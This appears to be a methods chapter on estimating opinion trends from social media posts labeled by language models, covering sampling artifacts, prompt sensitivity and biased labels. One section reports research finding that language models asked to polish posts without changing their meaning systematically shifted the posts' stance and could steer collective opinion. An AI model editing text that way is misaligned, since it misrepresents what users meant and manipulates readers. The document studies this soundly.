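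To see how this affects a trend, let *p* now be the share of people who support a policy. Let *a* be the average number of posts per supporter and *b* the average number per other person. Even if every label is correct:

share of supporting posts = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

When 40% of people support the policy and everyone posts equally often, 40% of posts are supportive. If the other 60% of people then post 12% less, the supportive share rises to 43%. This is the same three-point rise as before, but no posts were mislabeled and nobody changed their mind.

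Real changes in posting can be far larger. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) estimates which party's voters were writing the posts on Twitter, using the American National Election Studies, which survey representative samples of US citizens. When people are weighted by how often they posted, Democratic voters led by about 45 percentage points in 2020 and Republican voters led slightly in 2024, a swing of roughly 50 points. The margin in the national popular vote moved by about six points between the two elections. The 50 points are approximate because Törnberg had to convert answers such as "multiple times per day" into rough monthly counts, but the gap between 50 and six is too wide for that to matter much.

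Most of the Democrats stayed on the platform, and its users still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024, but many Democrats who kept visiting posted far less. The change would have looked modest in a count of accounts but like a reversal in a count of posts.

Some Twitter users did change their minds, however. *Buying Followers* (Serlin and Yorgason, 2026) tracked more than 8,000 people through repeated surveys with 145 questions. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, people who already used it became more conservative on economic and social issues, especially race, though not on climate. The rightward movement in posts thus came from real changes of opinion as well as from changes in who was posting. Serlin and Yorgason could isolate the changes of opinion because they surveyed the same people repeatedly, whereas a new sample of posts each month mixes the two.

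Public opinion can also appear to change when moderates post less. Törnberg found that people with the largest difference in warmth toward the two parties posted most about politics, while those who felt similarly about both posted least. Political posting declined overall between 2020 and 2024, but the difference in posting between strong partisans and moderates grew, particularly on Twitter. As moderates post less, the average post becomes more extreme even if nobody's views change.

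People also move between platforms. In the dissertation *The Expressed Public*, Li (2026) uses language models to infer who is posting and what stance they take, and concludes that platforms from Bluesky to Truth Social behave as distinct publics. If critics of a policy move from one platform to another, opposition falls on the first and rises on the second. A researcher who studied only one of them would report a change in opinion even if nobody had changed their mind.

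Li also finds that participation depends on events, which can favor one side for a while. In the study by Joseph and colleagues, posts about COVID-19 vaccines became common only once distribution began in late 2020, and most were about people getting vaccinated. A vaccination campaign gives supporters an occasion to post, though many may have held the same view for months without mentioning it.

### Automated accounts and AI-edited posts

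Some posts don't come from members of the population. Adding 53 supportive posts from automated accounts to 1,000 posts that are 40% supportive raises support to 43%. Keeping only one post per account per day would not help if each of the 53 came from a different account. The University of Illinois' *Rather than measuring information, social media polls are indicators of public engagement* (2024) describes how people can buy votes from such accounts to sway polls on social media. As far as the researchers know, the platforms neither monitor this nor disclose how often it happens. The same accounts can also post opinions. A campaign that runs steadily mostly distorts the estimated level of support, while one that begins between two measurements adds a false change to the estimate.

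AI-edited posts are harder to filter out because each one comes from a real person with a real opinion. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve human-written posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. They used five classifiers trained on human-labeled texts to score each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) before and after editing. The models often shifted the scores in a consistent direction. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, moved posts toward "in favor" on every topic tested except atheism. In the paper's illustrative example, a post suggesting that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalizing education becomes a call to embrace AI's potential to revolutionize it.

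In the main analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues kept only edited posts that stayed on the same side as the original, reasoning that people wouldn't publish a post that contradicted them. The edits they measured therefore made opinions sound stronger or weaker without reversing them. In a count of "for", "against" and "neutral" posts, such edits would probably affect hedged posts, which a model might label "neutral" before editing and "for" afterwards. If more people began using an editing tool between two dates, measured support could rise even though their opinions stayed the same. The size of this effect on real platforms is unknown. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts, but it discontinued the tool in 2026.

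The edited posts could eventually change opinions too. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this by making each person's opinion a weighted average of their original opinion and the posts they see, after an AI system has shifted those posts. In an invented example, everyone starts at 0.40 on the 0-to-1 scale, weights their original opinion and the posts equally, and reads posts that the AI has moved a tenth of the way toward 1. At first, the posts average 0.46 while opinions are still at 0.40. People then adjust to what they read, until opinions settle at about 0.45 and posts at about 0.51. Half of the measured shift is then a real change in opinion, and the rest is still an artifact of the AI's edits.

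### Comparing trends in posts with surveys

If all these effects were small, opinion measured from posts would rise and fall with survey results for the same population. Few studies test this over time, and their results are mixed.

Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, made one of the most direct comparisons between estimates based on model labels and polls. They collected Twitter accounts that had mentioned Trump or Biden before the 2020 US election. For 4,459 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo inferred the person's vote, age, sex, education and other characteristics from their profile and ten tweets. A statistical model then estimated support within demographic groups and weighted the groups by their share of the population. Over the last 30 days of the campaign, the daily estimates correlated with FiveThirtyEight's polling average at 0.83 for the Democratic vote,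 but only 0.2 for the Republican vote.

Even the 0.83 partly reflects data other than posts. The statistical model also included daily economic figures and the president's daily approval rating, which comes from surveys. Cerina and Duch also used FiveThirtyEight's national polling average to correct the overall level of support, because the accounts they sampled leaned so heavily toward Democrats. However, that average is an imperfect standard for daily change, since the trends they estimated from the American National Election Studies were also largely uncorrelated with it.

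Cerina and Duch's most useful result for judging trends comes from having crowd workers label nearly the same accounts as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The crowd workers' labels showed the Republican margin falling during the campaign, but the model's labels, based on ten tweets per person, did not. The decline did appear when the model read only five tweets per person for a larger sample of 30,154 people. Cerina and Duch considered whether Republicans had become quieter as the election approached, as the "spiral of silence" theory would predict for people who feel outnumbered. They think poor labeling is more likely, because a real change in who was speaking should also have appeared in the ten-tweet labels, which covered mostly the same people. This is a good argument, though they trust the ten-tweet labels partly because the resulting trend looked more like the polls.

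A high correlation with results across states doesn't show that the method measures change well. Its election-day estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with those results, but so did a simple benchmark that added the national swing to each state's 2016 result. A better test is how well the estimates predict which states moved more than the country as a whole. For the Democratic vote, the ten-tweet estimates explained 22% of the variation in how states moved relative to the country, compared with 62% for FiveThirtyEight's forecast.

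*PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) applied the method to a live election, using GPT-4o to read the posts and images of X users for five polls during the 2024 US campaign. The model's training ended in 2023, so it couldn't have included the outcome. The last poll, with 1,054 users, predicted the winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.), though most of these were never in doubt. The test of whether the five polls tracked change over time was inconclusive, so the method's accuracy in predicting the election doesn't show whether it can follow opinion from month to month.

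Models have done better at tracking emotions. *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (2024) fine-tuned a separate version of a small Llama 3 model on each week's British tweets, asked each version the polling firm YouGov's mood questions, and recorded the probability of each answer. The estimates for feelings such as fear and happiness had strong positive correlations with YouGov's weekly surveys. Many people feel frightened in the same week for the same reason, and say so. Views on a policy usually move more slowly, so the same artifacts are larger relative to the change being measured.

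An estimate can also match a survey closely because of data other than the posts. *Using COVID-19 Vaccine Attitudes Found in Tweets to Predict Vaccine Perceptions* (Sigalo and Frias-Martinez, 2023) compared tweets from 14 US metropolitan areas with nine waves of the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey. The researchers used a word-scoring tool instead of a language model, and report that tweets predicted vaccine attitudes well. However, their statistical models also included the survey week and the metropolitan area. Willingness to get vaccinated differed between cities and changed as the rollout progressed, so a model given only the place and date might have predicted it well too.

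Counting posts instead of taking shares creates a different kind of misleading correlation. *Modeling Behavior and Vaccine Hesitancy Using Twitter-Derived US Population Sentiment* compared tweets with the number of people getting a first vaccine dose. During the Omicron wave, first doses had a correlation of 0.80 with the number of positive tweets and 0.79 with the number of negative tweets. Both kinds of tweet probably increased because vaccines were in the news, so the first correlation doesn't show that growing enthusiasm led people to get vaccinated. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, days with more negative sentiment had slightly more vaccinations (a correlation of 0.15), and days with more positive sentiment had fewer (−0.23). These results show how easily a correlation with posts can mislead, although vaccination also depends on supply and employers' rules, not only on attitudes.

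Comparisons between places don't show whether posts would reveal a change within one state or country either. *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024) found a correlation of 0.63 between the share of a state's Twitter users who favored masks and the share of people there who supported masking in a July 2020 survey. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) extracted personal values from Reddit posts in 32 countries and found essentially no relationship with questionnaire results, with an average correlation of −0.03. People stated clear positions on masks, a prominent partisan issue, but few go on Reddit to state their basic values.

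### What open-ended survey answers avoid

Open-ended survey answers avoid several of these problems because researchers choose whom to survey and when. Each person counts only once, however much they write, and surveys can reach undecided people who would never have posted. The model can still mislabel the answers, so the same formula for measured change applies.

But not everyone invited to a survey responds. In the waves of the Household Pulse Survey that Sigalo and Frias-Martinez used, between 6.4% and 7.5% of the people selected did. Suppose 40% of a population supports a policy, and 7.5% of supporters respond but only 6.6% of everyone else does. Supporters then make up 43% of respondents. If both groups had responded at the same rate in the previous survey, this difference of less than one percentage point would make support appear to have risen three points when it hadn't changed. Weighting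 the answers by age or education corrects this only as far as those characteristics explain who responds. It can't correct for people who respond because of their opinion on the policy itself.

Open-ended questions can get fewer responses because writing a few sentences takes more effort than choosing an option. People with strong feelings may be more willing to answer, and a scandal or a new law can make one side more willing than before. Some respondents also have a chatbot write their answers, as Pew Research Center suspected in its 2024 survey, so any bias in the chatbot's wording can affect the measurement here too.

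A survey can stop asking people a question once they act on their views. The Household Pulse Survey asked about plans to get vaccinated only if respondents had not yet had a shot. Willing people were no longer asked once they got vaccinated, so the number who said they planned to get a vaccine could fall even if nobody's attitude changed.

Surveys allow a check that posts usually don't, because researchers can ask the same respondents an open question and a multiple-choice question on the same topic. If the labeled answers to the open question move by three points and the multiple-choice answers don't move, and the researchers compare only people who answered both, then differences in who took the survey can't explain the gap. The cause must be what people chose to write or how the model labeled it.

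## How prompts, model choice and repeated runs alter the labels

The labels for a set of posts can change when a researcher reruns the same prompt, rewords it, or switches models, even if the posts and the codebook stay the same. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, recommend checking each of these separately, with several runs of one prompt, several prompts for one model, and several models. In their tests on business texts, choices such as which model to use or how to word the prompt moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

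As with disagreements between coders, the direction of these label changes matters more than their number, and rewording a prompt can shift many labels in the same direction.

### Running the same prompt again

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. For a borderline post, it might give "against" 55% and "neutral" 45%. A setting called *temperature* determines how the software chooses between them. At a temperature of 1, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so it would label this post neutral in about 45% of runs. Lower temperatures favor the more likely token, and at zero the software always chooses it.

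A temperature of zero should produce the same label every time, but it may not, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of the steps. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round to 1,010. The chips that run language models do many additions in parallel, and the order can depend on which other prompts a chip is processing at that moment. A company that hosts a model processes prompts from many customers together, and the customers can't control the mix.

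In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts alongside varying sets of other prompts and recorded how the probabilities changed. In all four models they tested, the changes were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. At temperature zero, a label can change only if the top two options are almost tied, so a post that the model labels "against" with 99% probability will keep that label.

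Few posts are that close, so the effect on labels is usually small. In *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, Nguyen and Kim (2025) labeled tweets at temperature zero, and the scores barely varied between runs. In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026) repeated each of 12 labeling tasks 30 times at a temperature of 0.1 and mostly found high agreement. The main exception was guessing people's votes from short profiles that left out their party and ideology, which gave the model little information.

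Even when individual labels change, the total changes little. If 100 of 2,000 posts were equally likely to be labelled "against" or "neutral", the number labelled "against" would typically vary by chance by about five, or a quarter of a percentage point.

A repeatable label can still be wrong, and the temperature can change the total. Suppose the model gives each of those 100 posts a 55% probability of "against". It labels all 100 "against" at temperature zero, but only about 55 at a temperature of 1. Measured opposition would therefore differ by more than two points on every run. A comparison between two dates needs the same temperature as well as the same prompt.

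### Asking the same question in other words

Content analysts have long checked whether one coder gives the same labels on a second reading, and whether different coders agree. Barrie and colleagues apply both checks to language models with the *prompt stability score*, which is Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement coefficient introduced earlier. Each repeated run of one prompt counts as a coder in the first check, and each rewording of the prompt counts as a coder in the second.

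Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, uses a simpler measure, the *pairwise agreement rate*:

pairwise agreement rate = texts that both prompts label the same / all texts

Twenty prompts form 190 pairs, and Liu reports the average agreement rate across pairs and how much it varies. If the labels have an order, close but different labels count as partial agreement. Unlike alpha, the rate does not correct for chance agreement, so it can look high simply because one label is common.

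Both measures differ somewhat from agreement between people. Two coders bring different knowledge to a text, so their agreement is some evidence that the codebook is clear. Two rewordings of a prompt go to the same model, which can misread a post the same way both times. High agreement between rewordings therefore shows that the wording makes little difference, but the labels may still be wrong.

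Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning, half formal and half conversational, and had two small models use them at temperature zero to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer each one asks for, such as a number, a person or a location. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 0.546 to 0.808 depending on the prompt. Its best prompt told it to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer, while its worst asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy varied more, from 0.392 to 0.756.

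The second task was to rate how true political statements are on a six-level scale. The average closeness to the correct rating hardly changed with the prompt's wording, and Liu concludes that factual knowledge anchors the labels. But this measure gives partial credit for near misses, and many individual labels did change. Pairs of prompts produced exactly the same label for only 46% to 71% of statements.

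Two of the tasks in Barrie and colleagues' study involved stance, unlike either of Liu's. In both, GPT-3.5 labeled political tweets as for or against Trump, but only one task included a "none" option. A separate program reworded the prompt, very lightly at first and then more and more freely. The stance tasks were among those whose stability score fell quickly below 0.8 or fluctuated widely while the rewordings were still close to the original. Repeated runs of a single prompt had agreed well, so a researcher who tested only those would have missed this instability.

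GPT-3.5 is an old model, and better ones are probably less sensitive to changes in the prompt. On party manifestos, GPT-4o's labels were much more stable under rewording than those of DeepSeek-R1 8B, a small open model. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for labeling research papers. Reordering the answer options or reversing the question changed fewer labels in models with 70 and 405 billion parameters than in smaller ones, but it still changed a noticeable share.

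### Why general prompting advice is unreliable

Guides to labeling with language models often recommend using a larger model, including a few labeled examples in the prompt, opening the prompt by telling the model it is an expert, or instructing it to reason step by step. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested this advice on six open models released in 2024 or 2025. The models labeled how far speakers in EU Council debates approved of a proposal, how European Parliament speeches described the impacts of climate change, whether economic news was positive, and what New Zealand parliamentary speeches were about.

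A different model came first on each of the four tasks. Model size predicted performance poorly, since the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 beat the 70-billion one on average. The effect of each piece of advice depended on the model and the task, which statisticians call an *interaction*. The table shows some of the largest effects on F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Model and task | Change to the prompt | F1 before | F1 after |
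|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek R1, climate impacts** | Labeled examples | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| **Llama 3.1, climate impacts** | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| **Llama 3.1, climate impacts** | Expert role | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| **DeepSeek R1, economic news** | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.71 | 0.47 |

Averaged over all the models, the expert role and the step-by-step instruction had almost no effect. Labeled examples slightly worsened the results of GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two models that had done best without them. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because the models ran at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0.

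A technique that worked in one study may therefore not work in another. McLaren and colleagues suggest starting with several models and a plain prompt that states the codebook, picking the model whose labels come closest to human labels on the actual task, and trying examples or other techniques only if the result isn't good enough. They also recommend setting aside some human-labeled texts for a final check, because researchers who try many prompts may pick one that happens to suit the texts used for tuning or that gives the result they hoped for.

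Examples and prompt style had little effect on F1 for approval in Council debates, the task most like stance detection. This is mildly reassuring for studies of opinion, but two prompts with the same F1 can still give different estimates of support, because one may mistake neutral posts for support while the other mistakes support for neutrality.

### How a prompt can shift the share of support

In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) examined label totals as well as accuracy. They had GPT-3.5 rate the sentiment of 2,210 movie reviews, with and without asking it to explain each answer. The table merges their two positive categories into one and their two negative categories into another.

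| | Human labels | Model, label only | Model, label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 41% | 38% | 18% |
| **Neutral** | 18% | 20% | 54% |
| **Negative** | 41% | 42% | 27% |

Asking for an explanation more than halved the positive share of reviews. Leaving out the neutral reviews doesn't remove the shift, because the positive share of the remaining reviews also fell, from 48% to 40%. Atreja and colleagues don't know why. The model is obsolete and the task was sentiment, so the size of the shift is weak evidence of how much stance labels would change today. But the result does show that an instruction with no apparent bearing on the question can shift the labels a long way in one direction.

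Some changes to a prompt alter the question itself, and using a better model will not make them harmless. Removing the neutral option is one example. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) uses a prompt that allows only "FAVOR" or "AGAINST". A researcher might use such a prompt on the Reddit posts about data centers, of which a model had labeled 12% for, 31% against and 57% as having no stance. If the model then split the posts with no stance evenly, measured support would rise to 41%. If it labeled a quarter of them "for", support would be 26%. The posts are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the model labels posts that fit neither option.

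The wording of the target also affects the labels. Liu, Chieu and Chen (2023), in *Multi-label and Multi-target Sampling of Machine Annotation for Computational Stance Detection*, asked older models about tweets on atheism, naming the target as "atheism", "no belief in gods", "religion" or "believe in god", and swapping "for" and "against" for the last two. The scores differed across all four targets and were much higher with "religion" than with "atheism". Changing the order of the answer options also changed the results, especially for "none". The targets gave different results partly because they aren't true opposites, since someone can dislike both churches and campaigning atheists. Similarly, the same posts would show different levels of support for "lockdowns" and "closing businesses" even if the model labelled every post correctly.

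Background information can also change the labels. Nguyen and Kim gave eight models a Wikipedia excerpt or web search results about the target along with each tweet, expecting this to help with posts that assume some knowledge. In most cases the labels became less accurate. GPT-4o mini labeled 64% of tweets about COVID-19 measures correctly without background information and 55% with the Wikipedia text. When the researchers deliberately slanted the text for or against the target, it labeled 52% correctly in both cases.

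To find out why, Nguyen and Kim had four of the models state which stance the background text itself took. They then calculated the *net adoption rate*:

net adoption rate = share of tweets labeled with the background's stance when the model sees the background − the same share when it doesn't

If the background favors the target, this rate is the change in measured support. The average rate was positive in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, so the labels usually moved toward the stance the background text seemed to take. More of these moves made a correct label wrong than made a wrong label correct. Longer texts were also associated with more "favor" labels. Accuracy still fell in most cases when the models were told to use the information without adopting its stance. All four models were small and from 2024, and larger models may distinguish better between the two texts.

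Context can also help. Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, tested several kinds of context on four open models, three of them newer than any that Nguyen and Kim used. A short description of the target raised the average F1 by 5.1 points (on a scale of 100) on one set of American tweets and by 3.5 on tweets about company mergers, but made almost no difference on German tweets about COVID-19 measures. Perhaps a short, neutral definition contains less stance for a model to copy than an encyclopedia article does. Adding other tweets by the same author raised F1 by 4.5 points on American tweets about COVID-19 but lowered it by 3.2 on the merger tweets. The models seemed to have difficulty telling useful context from irrelevant context.

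Giving a model an author's other posts also changes the label from a description of one post to a guess about the author's views. In an example from *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), a model found no stance on abortion in a tweet that didn't mention it, but answered "against" after reading two more tweets by the same person. Human coders agreed with both labels. Researchers who start adding other posts partway through a study will find fewer neutral posts, even if no one has become more outspoken.

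### Why a fixed prompt may not fix the trend

Researchers can prevent the worst artifacts by using one prompt, one model and one set of settings for every date. If Atreja and colleagues had been tracking opinion and had started asking the model for explanations halfway through, they would have recorded a sharp drop in enthusiasm for the same movies. With a fixed prompt, a constant bias cancels out when the researcher subtracts one date's result from another's, provided that the company doesn't change the model in the meantime.

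But a prompt that stays the same can have a bias that changes, because the bias depends on the posts. Suppose the prompt without a neutral option always labels a quarter of neutral posts "for" and the rest "against". Here are two months in which people post about data centers:

| | First month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly for** | 12% | 12% |
| **Truly against** | 31% | 51% |
| **Truly neutral** | 57% | 37% |
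| **Measured support** | 26% | 21% |
| **Measured opposition** | 74% | 79% |

With this prompt, measured support falls by five points although actual support hasn't changed, and measured opposition rises by five points although actual opposition has risen by 20. Specificity in the earlier formula rises from 84% to 89% because fewer of the non-supporting posts are of the kind that the model mislabels with this prompt, even though the prompt and model are the same. Offering a neutral option could reduce this error, but if a prompt leads the model to mislabel one kind of post, the bias will change whenever that kind becomes more or less common.

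### Voting over prompts and averaging over models

To reduce the effect of prompt wording, Liu labels each text with several prompts and keeps the label that most of them produce, instead of looking for the best prompt. For GPT-4o mini on the question-sorting task, average agreement was 0.71 between two single prompts, nearly 0.9 between two groups of five, and 0.95 between two groups of ten. Voting over ten prompts also raised accuracy by about 9%, at ten times the cost. The agreement figures are somewhat inflated, because two groups of ten drawn at random from the same 20 prompts would share five on average. Still, even three prompts removed much of the variation, and labeling is cheap enough that many studies could afford to use three.

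Liu warns that voting can also entrench an error that most of the prompts make. Suppose five prompts label 200 posts and make mistakes independently. On 100 ordinary posts, each prompt has a 30% chance of being wrong, equally often in either direction. The other 100 posts are neutral but angrily worded, and each prompt has a 70% chance of labeling one "against". A single prompt makes about 100 mistakes, 30 on the ordinary posts and 70 on the angry ones. A majority vote also makes about 100, but 16 are on the ordinary posts and 84 on the angry ones. Because the mistakes on ordinary posts cancel out, the overcount of opposition grows from 70 posts to 84, even as the labels become more repeatable. Voting improved accuracy in Liu's test because most prompts were right about most questions.

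Averaging the final estimates has a similar limit. If three models put support at 36%, 40% and 44% when the true figure is 50%, the average is ten points too low and the range of estimates excludes the true figure. Models from different companies are more likely than rewordings of one prompt to produce different errors, so averaging over them should remove more error. But they are trained on much of the same text and given the same prompt. Nguyen and Kim examined four models from four companies, and nearly all of the averages moved toward the stance of the background text. An average over those models would keep most of that shift, and because the models agreed, the researcher would have no reason to suspect the text.

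## Errors that differ between groups of speakers

A model can be accurate on average and still misclassify one group's opinions more often than another's. This *differential error* can make two groups that agree appear to disagree, and it can create a false trend when one group starts to post more.

Suppose groups A and B both support a policy at 50%. The model's specificity is 0.90 for both groups, but its sensitivity is 0.90 for A and only 0.70 for B, perhaps because B's supporters use more slang. By the earlier formula, measured support is 0.90 × 50% + 0.10 × 50% = 50% in A and 0.70 × 50% + 0.10 × 50% = 40% in B. Now let B write more of the posts:

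| | B writes 20% of posts | B writes 50% of posts |
|---|---|---|
| **True support** | 50% | 50% |
| **Measured support** | 48% | 45% |
| **Sensitivity over all posts** | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Measured support falls by three points even though nobody has changed their mind and the model's error rates within each group are the same as before. A researcher who checked only the pooled labels would see sensitivity drop and might wrongly conclude that the model had changed.

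The errors also shrink real changes, by different amounts in each group. The multiplier from the earlier formula is 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B, so if a campaign raised support by ten points in both groups, measured support would rise by eight points in A and six in B.

The usual measure of such a gap is the *equal opportunity difference*:

equal opportunity difference = share of B's supporting texts labeled as supporting − the same share for A

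The difference here is 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20. A difference of zero would mean that the model finds supporters equally well in both groups. Researchers can calculate the difference for opposing texts in the same way.

Even equal error rates don't guarantee a fair comparison between groups, because the same rates distort different levels of opinion by different amounts. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) reports that Zephyr, a small open model, correctly estimated that 43% of a set of tweets were hateful because its errors cancelled out. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. With the same error rates, its estimate for a group whose tweets were 20% hateful would be 33%.

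### Dialect and text complexity

*Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, by Dubreuil and colleagues, measured equal opportunity differences for stance. The existing datasets labeled each post's stance but didn't describe its author, so the researchers inferred dialect and complexity from the text. An automatic classifier picked out tweets about Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump that resembled African American English or Standard American English. Dialect is not the same as race, since many Black Americans don't write in African American English. A readability formula based on sentence length and syllables per word sorted posts from a debate website, and a second set of tweets, into four levels of complexity.

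Only 339 of the 20,914 tweets about the three politicians counted as African American English. The researchers compared them with 1,000 samples of standard English tweets, each the same size and with the same balance of favorable and opposing tweets, and averaged the results. The table shows the average size of the differences, ignoring their direction.

| Model | Dialect | Text complexity |
|---|---|---|
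| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| **FLAN-T5 Large** | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| **Falcon 7B** | 0.07 | 0.20 |

In their abstract, Dubreuil and colleagues highlight a stereotype that links African American English with opposition to Trump, but in their results they describe "very little bias" for dialect, and the Trump pattern appears in one model, FLAN-T5. The averages in the table may also be mostly noise. They ignore the direction of each difference, so chance differences can't cancel out, and the 339 tweets are spread over three politicians and two stances, which leaves fewer than 60 per combination. By a rough calculation, a model that was equally accurate on both dialects would still show an average difference of about 0.05.

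The results for complexity are stronger but inconsistent. Simply written posts against marijuana were much less likely than other posts to be labeled "against", with a difference of about −0.4 for Mistral. There were probably only about 20 such posts, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-3.5 and Llama tended to label complex posts on gay rights "against", while complexity made almost no difference for posts on abortion. Three models tended to label complex posts as favorable to Barack Obama, and Falcon tended to do the opposite. Researchers therefore can't assume that simple writing shifts the labels in any particular direction.

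All five models are old, and four are small. Llama also gave neither of the two permitted answers for 61% of the tweets about politicians, which makes its figures hard to interpret.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested whether dialect affects how 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, annotate text. He wrote 20 messages in both standard English and African American Vernacular English, keeping the content the same, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about each version. All 19 models found anger more often in the African American Vernacular English version, by 15 percentage points on average, and 18 found it more toxic.

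Törnberg's result matters for stance, which he did not test, because models can mistake anger for opposition, as one did with the complaint about vaccine eligibility that ended in "KNOCK IT OFF". Supporters who write in this dialect may therefore be more likely to be labelled "against". His matched messages isolate dialect from other differences between speakers, but real posts may contain fewer dialect features than messages written for an experiment.

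Törnberg also argues that the usual check against a small human-labeled sample is unlikely to reveal such effects. If African American English were as rare as it was in the tweets about politicians, a random sample of 500 would contain about eight examples of it.

### When the text names a party

Sometimes a text reveals its author's party, or a researcher adds the party to the prompt. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, tested how seeing a party name affects human coders. Ten coders labeled 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative, or neutral/unclear. The researchers had replaced the real party names with one of four names at random, or with none. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could be attributed to the Greens or to the far-right Freedom Party. The Greens'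 name made the labels more positive and the Freedom Party's name made them more negative, while the names of the two mainstream parties had no detectable effect.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The mainstream parties' names also affected these models' labels. The Greens' name raised the share of positive labels by 13.9 percentage points and the center-left party's name by 6.7, while the Freedom Party's name lowered it by 15.9.

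The models seem to rely more on party names than people do, but the size of the difference depends on the calculation, so "twice as much" is too precise. In an earlier version of the study, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), Vallejo Vera and Driggers put the effect of the Greens' name at 22 points for human coders and 46 points for models. That calculation adjusts for how positive each statement already was, so it roughly describes a statement of middling tone, whose label a party name could easily change. The 13.9 points are an average that includes statements so clear that no name would change the label.

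When the center-left party's name was present, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative. Human coders changed their neutral labels about equally often in each direction, so more of their changes would cancel out in a total. Instructing the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. But party names had no systematic effect on 200 statements about mostly less divisive issues, so the problem may be largest on divisive issues, which opinion researchers most want to follow.

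A speaker's party can help a model label an ambiguous statement. If a politician wants to "take care of the situation with the immigrants," for example, their party is a fair clue to what they mean. Using party this way may well make labels more accurate overall, but it fails for people who disagree with their own party, and people who have recently changed their minds on a partisan issue often do. A model that relies heavily on party would tend to label them with their old position and so understate the change.

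No one seems to have published a rerun of this experiment on newer models, but identity cues affected later models on related tasks. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated how much they agreed with 4,800 statements. All four agreed less when the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the prompt attributed it to "a person" and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. A model that used this reasoning to code stance would label what the speaker is supposed to think, regardless of what they said.

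*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) reports a similar effect in Spanish. Models role-playing citizens judged identical posts attributed to three party leaders. Right-leaning characters penalized the center-left Pedro Sánchez most, while left-leaning ones penalized the far-right Santiago Abascal most. Both studies asked for reactions rather than labels under a codebook, so they show that names still influence models' judgments but not how often this causes coding errors.

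### Sentiment mistaken for stance

If a model infers stance from tone, it will misclassify angry supporters and cheerful opponents, and most of these errors will be in whichever group most often writes that way.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B too often labeled positive-sounding texts as supportive and negative-sounding ones as opposed. They measured this imbalance as the standard deviation of a model's recall across the stance labels, among texts with the same sentiment. If a model found 90% of the opposing texts but only 50% of the supporting ones, the score would be 20 points. With a plain prompt, the average scores on three datasets ranged from 17 to 29 points. A careful human coder would probably show some imbalance too, because an angry post is easier to identify as opposed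 than as supportive.

Telling the models that sentiment was a misleading clue helped little. Adding four worked examples to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's score on one dataset from 28.7 to 16.3 but raised Llama 2's from 16.9 to 22.6.

The same models were also biased toward particular labels, depending on the target. GPT-3.5's imbalance between labels averaged 5 points on tweets about Trump, Biden and Sanders, and 23 points on a dataset that included abortion, atheism and Hillary Clinton. The second dataset also had a "none" label, which may explain part of the difference.

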